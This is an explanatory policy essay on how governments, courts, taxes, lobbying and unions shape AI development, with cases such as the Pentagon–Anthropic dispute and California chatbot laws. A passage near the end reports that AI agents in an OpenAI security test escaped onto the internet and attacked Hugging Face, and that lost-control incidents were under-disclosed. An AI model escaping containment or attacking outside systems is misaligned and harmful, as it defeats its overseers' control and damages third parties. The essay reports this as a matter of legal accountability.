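Public demand can also create skills that private buyers need. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a certification standard for green buildings. They compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule. In the cities with the rule, private developers registered more buildings for certification, even though the rule did not apply to them, and more local architects and engineers qualified in the standard.

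Greener residents might explain both the rules and the private buildings, so Simcoe and Toffel matched cities on measures such as environmental preferences and used other statistical methods to isolate the rules' effect. They argue that the rules solved a coordination problem. Developers avoid a standard that few local architects know, which gives architects little reason to learn it. Independent testing of AI may have a similar problem. If public schools bought only tutoring software with proof that pupils learn from it, people would have a reason to start testing businesses, which private schools could also hire.

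A government can also pay others to buy technology. In 2008 only about one in ten US hospitals had even a basic electronic health record. A 2009 law offered hospitals and doctors bonuses for using certified software in specified ways, such as ordering prescriptions. The bonuses came to more than $30 billion. From 2015 hospitals and doctors that did not comply lost some of their public payments, and by then nearly all hospitals had certified software.

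Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) compared hospitals eligible for the subsidies with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the subsidies and by 14.2 points a year after they began. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The subsidies therefore probably added about 8 points a year.

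Doctors were less pleased with the result. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 doctors, who spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Doctors did paperwork before they had computers, so this does not prove the software made things worse. But in a national survey by Edward Melnick and colleagues (2020), doctors rated their record systems very low for usability, and those who gave the lowest ratings were more likely to report burnout.

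The software was only partly to blame. Lance Downing and colleagues (2018) reported that American doctors' notes were nearly four times as long as those of doctors in other countries who used the same software, which suggests that American billing and documentation rules made the notes longer. The subsidies rewarded things that officials could count, which did not include time with patients. A subsidy that paid schools for every pupil who logged in to an AI tutor could similarly achieve nearly universal adoption without improving learning.

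### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When a supplier refuses a condition, a government normally takes its business elsewhere. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further with Anthropic.

Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once it was deployed. Despite the limits, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and signed a two-year agreement with it in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

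In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered similar wording into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

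The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning one of his officials was still emailing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about contract wording, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

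The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. Spread evenly, it was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 1.8% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, that was about 0.15% of the $17 billion in quarterly revenue reported in Anthropic's securities filing. The threat to Anthropic's other business was far larger. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, although the dispute also won it some support from consumers.

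The government's best argument is that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model. It also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad.

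Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its lawsuits, Anthropic challenged the punishment but did not claim a right to keep the contract.

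Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decision.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Does a supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused a contract term |
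| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down one designation, the federal ban and the ban on dealings with contractors | Upheld the other designation |

As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the earlier ruling's conclusions under the narrower law. However, the two decisions differ on why the Pentagon acted.

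The district judge, Rita Lin, had strong evidence of retaliation. The government had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, which an official who feared sabotage would hardly do. It also discussed working with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos, after labelling the company a supply risk. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession weakens Judge Gregory Katsas's concern at the appeal hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, that the model was "still unpredictable".

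Katsas's majority opinion is more persuasive about future models. Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon has already installed, but the Pentagon will need newer ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The court held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". However, the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and every AI developer shapes its models through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

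Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

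The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether governments can steer AI by buying it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use through ordinary bargaining, but kept the last two despite threats worth billions. The Pentagon could still get AI without those limits because other companies were willing to sell it.

### A standard clause for federal buyers

In March, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many US agencies, proposed a standard clause for buying AI. The draft required suppliers to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. It also included the administration's "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order on "woke AI". These principles require language models that agencies buy to be truthful, and bar developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological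 judgments into the models' answers.

Contractors and software companies objected that the clause would override their normal commercial terms and restrict foreign components. They also complained that resellers would become responsible for models that other companies had trained. GSA extended the comment period, published a revised draft, and released the final text in October.

On ideology, the final clause requires reasonable efforts, whereas the draft's wording was firmer. Under a firm requirement, a supplier breaks its contract if its model gives a slanted answer about abortion, for example. Under the new wording, such an answer doesn't prove a breach, and the supplier has a good defence if it trained and tested the model carefully. An agency can still test the systems it buys, for example by asking the same question about politicians from both parties, and can stop buying one that does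 badly.

Other duties remain strict. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October and overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass most of the duties on to subcontractors that develop or run the model. The clause does not apply if a contractor uses a language model only for its own internal work. The clause is mainly meant to protect government data, which a company can do in a government version of its model without changing what it sells to anyone else.

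The Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that a memo from the Pentagon's head of contracting policy makes the "unbiased" principles mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the product and its risks. Buyers must get enough information to judge whether a model complies. According to the guidance, a contractor further from the original developer will usually have less of this information. A reseller, for example, may not know how the developer trained the model.

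### Whose goals does a contract enforce?

A contract enforces the goals of whoever controls the budget, and an election may change those goals. In October 2024 the Biden administration gave agencies detailed guidance on buying AI responsibly and protecting people's rights and safety. The Trump administration replaced that guidance six months later and then added its rules on ideology. A company that redesigned its products for every administration would be paying for changes that might last only four years.

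Neither side in the Pentagon dispute was defending a collectively agreed goal. Anthropic chose its two limits by itself, and Hegseth issued his rule in a memo. He had a better claim to democratic authority, because he answers to an elected president and his rule required suppliers to accept whatever the law allows. But if the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, as Anthropic argued, "all lawful uses" includes uses that legislators never considered. Congress could settle this by prohibiting particular uses. "All lawful uses" would then exclude them for every supplier, and none could win a contract by agreeing to them.

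The GSA clause came somewhat closer to collective agreement, since anyone could comment on the drafts. GSA must still hold a formal rulemaking, which will give the public another chance to comment. But contractors have the strongest reasons to read a long procurement text, and few people whose benefits depend on an agency's chatbot will hear of the clause.

Smaller public bodies can combine their demands. San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of local and state agencies have joined. Members share a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe how their systems work and perform. A single town has little influence over a large software company, but the company may find it cheaper to fill in one shared form than to negotiate with hundreds of towns.

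### Paying for something that does not exist yet

Governments usually choose among existing products, but they can also promise to buy a new one if somebody develops it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries.

A company that promised to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, received a share of the fund. Its share was

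$1.5 billion × (annual doses promised ÷ 200 million)

so a promise of 30 million doses earned $225 million. The company received that money as extra payments on its early deliveries, which helped it to recover the cost of a factory. Buyers paid only for vaccines that met the specification.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is only one comparison, and suitable pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development in 2009. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a commitment gets factories built than about whether it gets research started.

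A commitment could help a pro-worker tool that benefits someone other than its buyer, such as the one that retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. A government could promise developers $2,000 for each mechanic who uses their tool and then passes a practical exam without it. The government would pay $100 million if 50,000 mechanics passed and nothing if none did.

Such an exam would have to measure what the public wants, which is harder than checking whether a vaccine works. Developers might recruit the mechanics who would have passed anyway, so the government should pay only for improvement over a comparison group. It would also have to keep the same price and exam for several years while AI changed every few months. If AI learned to do the mechanics' work, the government could be paying for a skill that nobody needed.

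### Building a public model

If companies will not sell what the public wants, a government can build it. Switzerland has made one of the most complete attempts. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Anyone can download the model, and the developers also published its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies would have a commercial reason to support.

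The Swiss team also tried to build public values into its model. It wrote a charter based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it in training to score answers on controversial subjects. Residents in a small survey largely approved of the charter. This involved the public much less than a citizens' assembly would, but the public's representatives can at least question the institutions that wrote the charter.

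Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million hours of computing time on advanced chips. At commercial rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $12–18 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, a commercial model released two months before Apertus, and used roughly 75 times as much computation. A rich country could afford $490 million once, but it would find it harder to spend more than that every year and to recruit researchers whom frontier companies also want.

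The difference in spending affects what the models can do. On release, Apertus did well against other fully open models but trailed the best downloadable commercial models, especially in mathematics and programming. Frontier companies have since moved much further ahead. An employer who wants AI to complete whole software projects has little reason to choose Apertus, so it puts little pressure on the companies that sell such tools. It is more useful for translation, research and public services that must keep their data in the country.

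A public model can also show how much freedom companies have to change their practices. The Swiss team left out websites that had asked AI developers not to use their text, including those that asked only after the text was collected. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025), including members of that team, trained small models with and without such websites. Respecting the requests made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as medicine. A company that says it cannot respect these requests would have to explain why these results don't apply to its larger models.

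Governments can avoid most of the cost of building a model by adapting one that a company has already released for download. Singapore's national AI programme did this in 2025, when it built a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. The programme could add languages and change how the model answered, but Alibaba had already chosen most of the training data.

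## Can laws, liability and taxes change what is profitable to build?

Unlike a government contract, which affects only the companies that want it, laws, lawsuits and taxes affect every company in a government's territory. They can make a harmful product less profitable or a useful one more profitable. If they do this for long enough, they may also change what companies invent.

### Why research keeps its direction

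Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can produce the same goods with clean or dirty machines. Each scientist chooses which kind to improve, and one who succeeds earns the profits from the better machine for one period. Clean research is more profitable than dirty research if the following product is above 1:

chance of success × price^(1/(1−α)) × market size × quality

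Each term is the clean sector's figure divided by the dirty sector's, and α is the machines' share of production costs. Quality matters because scientists build on existing machines, and a 10% improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one. Market size also favours the sector with more users, but price favours the lagging sector because it produces less and can charge more.

The balance depends on how easily one kind of machine can replace the other. If they are close substitutes, customers move to the better kind, scientists follow the customers, and the quality gap widens. Suppose α is one third and customers cut their relative use of clean inputs by 3% whenever the relative price rises by 1%. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, the model's formulas imply that clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research, so no scientists choose to do it.

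A subsidy that raises the profit from clean research a little more than two and a half times would lead every scientist to choose it. If clean machines then improve by 10% per period while nobody improves the dirty ones, the government can stop the subsidy after eight periods, because clean research will be more profitable without it. If the government waited until dirty machines were four times as good as clean ones, it would have to pay the subsidy for 15 periods.

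This hopeful result requires clean and dirty machines to be close substitutes. If clean machines replace dirty ones less easily, research can shift permanently towards clean machines while dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to keep intervening. If production needs both kinds, scientists work on whichever lags, even without a subsidy, and a temporary intervention has no lasting effect. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues also recommend combining a tax on pollution with support for clean research, because a tax used alone to cut pollution and redirect research would be needlessly high.

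### The evidence from cars

The best test of the theory comes from the car industry. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016) sorted patents from 80 countries into clean ones, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, and dirty ones for combustion engines. In their main analysis, they followed about 3,400 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which excluded most trivial ones.

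Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of tax, and car makers sell in different countries. The researchers therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, giving more weight to countries where the firm had patented most before the study began. They could then compare firms facing different price changes in the same year, adjusting for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide trends.

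A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they and the inventors around them had patented before, as the model predicts. In a simulation with the fuel price 40% above its 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock in about 15 years.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues cite research that found air conditioners became cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. The review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* found ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

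AI differs from cars in ways that weaken the comparison. A government can tax each litre of petrol, but it has no similar way to measure dependence on a chatbot or the skills a worker loses. Progress on combustion engines does little for batteries, whereas a better general-purpose model can improve both a tutor that teaches pupils and one that does their homework. Tools that support people may therefore never fall as far behind as electric cars did, but subsidising them would not hold back automation either. A temporary subsidy is more likely to have a lasting effect if it pays for something that only the human-centred product needs, such as records of which explanations helped pupils to solve the next problem.

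Cars also changed slowly enough for a 15-year policy to make sense. An AI developer may replace its main model several times before a legislature passes its first AI tax.

### Taxes on people and software

Taxes already influence whether employers automate. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $115 if software does. Without taxes, an employer would hire the person. If taxes add 30% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, the person costs $130 and the software $120.75, so the employer automates.

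The employer saves $9.25, but the software uses $15 more in resources than the worker did. Both amounts come out of tax revenue, which falls from $30 to $5.75. At these tax rates, an employer will buy software that costs up to 24% more than the worker before tax.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American labour was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, where the higher figure includes the benefits that people lose when they earn more. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a tax reform in 2017. About half of the decline before that reform came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of an investment sooner.

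The most generous deductions in the 2017 law were temporary, so rates rose again as they expired. Congress restored them permanently in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the change for corporations:

| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
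| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training staff in skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

A negative tax rate on research is a subsidy, so the government pays companies to do research regardless of whether the result will replace workers or make them more capable. Training also gets about the same tax treatment as software, so the tax code mainly disfavours wages.

These cuts probably changed employers' decisions less than one would expect from the percentages. The rates apply to the return on an investment, not to its price, and software loses value so fast that the return is a small part of its yearly cost. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the 2025 law made business assets 2.3% cheaper to use, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. Many employers also subscribe to AI services. They can deduct the fee immediately, as they can a wage, so for them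 the main tax difference between AI and a worker is the tax on the worker's pay.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18% for labour and 27% for capital. Changing to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4%, although they value the overall gain at only 0.4% of consumption. If Congress kept the 2010s rates, they would add an automation tax of about 10%, so that firms automated a task only if it cut costs by more than that. The employer in the example would save only 7%, and so would keep the worker. The tax would not apply to machines doing work that people no longer do, but officials would have to decide which software replaces a worker and which assists one.

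ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, disputes the comparison between labour and machinery taxes and argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation adds that workers replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other productive work. Both objections are stronger against a new tax on machines than against a lower tax on wages. But a government that cut wage taxes would have to find the revenue elsewhere, and the cut would do little for a goal such as preserving skill, because it would reward all employment equally.

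### Teenagers and companion chatbots

The clearest record of how lawsuits and laws affect AI products comes from teenagers' use of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced the first major case. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

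| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Within a day, the company announces suicide-prevention messages and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, and federal regulators question seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls a month after the suit |
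| October 2025 | California passes SB 243, and US senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, and Character.AI and Google agree to settle with several families | OpenAI begins to estimate users' ages from their behaviour |
| September 2026 | California passes a stricter law | Most duties begin in July 2027 |

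Lawsuits best explain the earliest changes, because no law yet required them and the companies acted within days or weeks of the suits. The companies must have started work on some of these features before the suits, since training and testing a new model takes longer than three days. A suit may therefore have affected the date of a release more than its content.

OpenAI may have introduced parental controls for several reasons. It needed a defence in court, and it also needed the goodwill of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had raised the deaths with the company while reviewing its reorganisation. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that he was pleased with its response. The following month, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

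Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was the most costly of these changes, and SB 243 cannot explain it. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 243 required companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. If operators knew a user was a minor, they also had to issue break reminders every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. None of this required a company to exclude anyone. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, and it announced the decision a day after the senators proposed their ban. The pending lawsuits gave it another reason. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it could exclude them and keep most of its business.

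SB 243 probably changed little at OpenAI, which introduced break reminders in August 2025, before the governor signed the law. It may have mattered more to small companies that had not been sued. It also lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation and stops the larger companies from quietly removing safeguards they had already added.

The new law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, goes much further. Operators must find out each user's age or treat every user as a child. If they admit children, they must assess risks before a release, pay for independent audits and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also limits how long minors may use a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

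The rule on notifications restricts one way a chatbot can bring a lonely user back, which the OECD's reference to "autonomy" never did. But the rule protects only children, and a company can avoid most of the law by excluding them. Some teenagers would then lose a useful product, and others would find a chatbot that ignores the law.

Lawsuits work best for a harm with an identifiable victim and a date. A person who loses touch with friends over two years of chatting with an AI has little chance of proving what caused it. Settlements also leave the law unclear, because no court decides whether the company was at fault.

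### Fines and frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the most capable models. It grew out of a report by independent scholars after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

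The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year comes to about $76,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 and 39 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |

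The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows a fine worth 11 days of revenue. As in the two-company game, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from rushing to deter it. Suppose OpenAI could release a model a week early by skipping a required test, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, or about $7.7 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed about $31 million to outweigh the gain.

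SB 53 may still matter because it makes companies put their promises in writing. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had compared OpenAI's releases with the company's published commitments. The group found that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. An outside group could not have made that comparison without a published commitment. However, companies can also respond by promising less.

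In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI on California's behalf under two older and broader laws. The suit concerns an incident in July, when AI agents in a security test escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

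The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. It also argues, as economists do about externalities, that other people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a company's experiments. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect its own customer data and that it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

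The size of any penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, each liable for up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each entity, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld more than 240,000 violations against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was $302 million, which is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue.

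A court order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine. The state wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from breaking the law. If OpenAI could not run certain experiments until it had secured its test systems, safety would become a condition of developing the next model. The state's claim rests partly on public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. Such claims have a mixed record. Californian cities and counties won $305 million from paint makers over lead in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply public nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

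### What rules cost smaller companies

Some products disappear when rules make them more expensive. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The regulation requires a legal basis for handling personal data and gives people rights over it. About a third of the apps left the store, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. The researchers estimated that users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

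The exits alone may not have mattered much, because many of the apps had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since nobody can tell in advance which will become popular. But the regulation affected developers all over the world at once, so there was no clean comparison group, and Google was changing its store rules in the same period. The estimate of lost value also leaves out any gains in privacy.

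Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found evidence that the GDPR favoured large firms. Soon after the rules took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers. Concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google gained market share. The number of suppliers had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

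Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $500,000 audit would take a quarter of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million, but only seven minutes of OpenAI's revenue. SB 53 avoids this problem by exempting developers below its revenue threshold from most of its duties. The new chatbot law cannot do so as easily, because a small companion app can harm a child as badly as a large one. The law will probably push some small operators to exclude minors or leave California, so larger companies will have fewer competitors for teenage users.

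### How companies influence the rules

Companies try to influence laws before they take effect. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 American elections. It opposes strict state regulation of AI, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

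OpenAI earns as much as Leading the Future's $125 million in little more than a day. Such a fund can deter legislation without winning every race, because a legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Ordinary lobbying costs even less. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After companies objected, the governor negotiated fines a tenth as large and removed the prohibition. The final text largely follows SB 53, so companies do not have to meet two different sets of rules.

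OpenAI changed its position on chatbot law in California. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a child-protection bill sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The governor vetoed the bill. Common Sense Media then proposed putting similar rules to a public vote, and in December OpenAI responded with a rival proposal that, according to CalMatters (2026), mirrored a bill the governor had already signed.

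In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint proposal that included age checks, independent audits, and bans on advertising aimed at children and on manipulation through emotional dependency (Common Sense Media, 2026). The compromise dropped the ban Common Sense Media had originally proposed on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Other child-safety groups said the compromise would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

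OpenAI later supported SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine, which contains several of the same ideas. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI defended chatbot memory as part of a safe experience for teenagers, but the law requires operators to turn long-term memory off by default for children. The company may have preferred a rule it had helped to shape to one imposed by voters or a jury. It had also already built parental controls and age estimation, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor with neither.

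Other companies try to narrow a law's scope. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to word state chatbot rules to exempt some key products. A law's definitions matter as much as its fines. SB 1119 covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. If it covered only apps sold as companions, it would not cover the product that Adam Raine used. Some companies also support federal efforts to override state laws, which 36 state attorneys general opposed in November 2025.

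## Can workers and customers press for agreed goals?

Workers can put pressure on companies by refusing to work, and customers can do so by taking their money elsewhere, without waiting for a legislature. The best-known attempt by workers to set terms for AI came from Hollywood.

### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Its agreement with the studios that September included these terms:

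- A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it supplies came from AI.
- A studio cannot make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to with the studio's consent.
- The guild can still argue that training AI on writers' scripts breaks the agreement or the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) listed this among the key terms.

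The rule on pay changes studios' incentives the most. Without it, a studio could have generated a poor draft for almost nothing, then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for rewrites.

The next round of talks took less than a month, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The new contract runs until May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds a requirement that studios notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The summary does not mention a right to block a licence or receive a share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the summary as "fairly light" on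 AI.

The guild had a more urgent problem, because jobs had become scarcer and healthcare more expensive. It won at least $321 million more for its health fund. A union bargains over all its demands at once, so protection from AI has to compete with health insurance. A strike is probably also less of a threat when the industry is shrinking.

If a studio breaks the agreement, the guild can take the claim to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The 2026 deal renewed the panel of arbitrators in Los Angeles and provided five for New York. In the Writers Guild of America's announcement that members had ratified the deal, the president of its eastern branch said the unions would turn to enforcement while they "monitor the industry trends around streaming and AI". But the guild can only act on violations it discovers. A writer may not recognise an undisclosed AI draft, and an executive who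 outlines a series with a chatbot before hiring anyone leaves little trace.

These terms govern how studios use AI. OpenAI and its competitors did not sign the agreement, and it does not require any tool to work differently. The notice about licences comes closest to affecting design, because it concerns training data, but it does not apply when a developer trains on scripts without a licence. Studios usually own the scripts, so they are the ones who can sue for copyright infringement. The guild urged them to sue in December 2024. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, although they had commercial reasons of their own.

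A developer's own staff can affect its decisions more directly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees changed what the company was willing to sell for about seven years, until Google withdrew that promise in February 2025.

### Works councils and new machines

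Most workers who use AI do not write scripts or build models. In Germany, workers in a plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The employer must consult the council about new technology and needs its agreement on matters such as monitoring and working hours. The council can also oppose a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule it.

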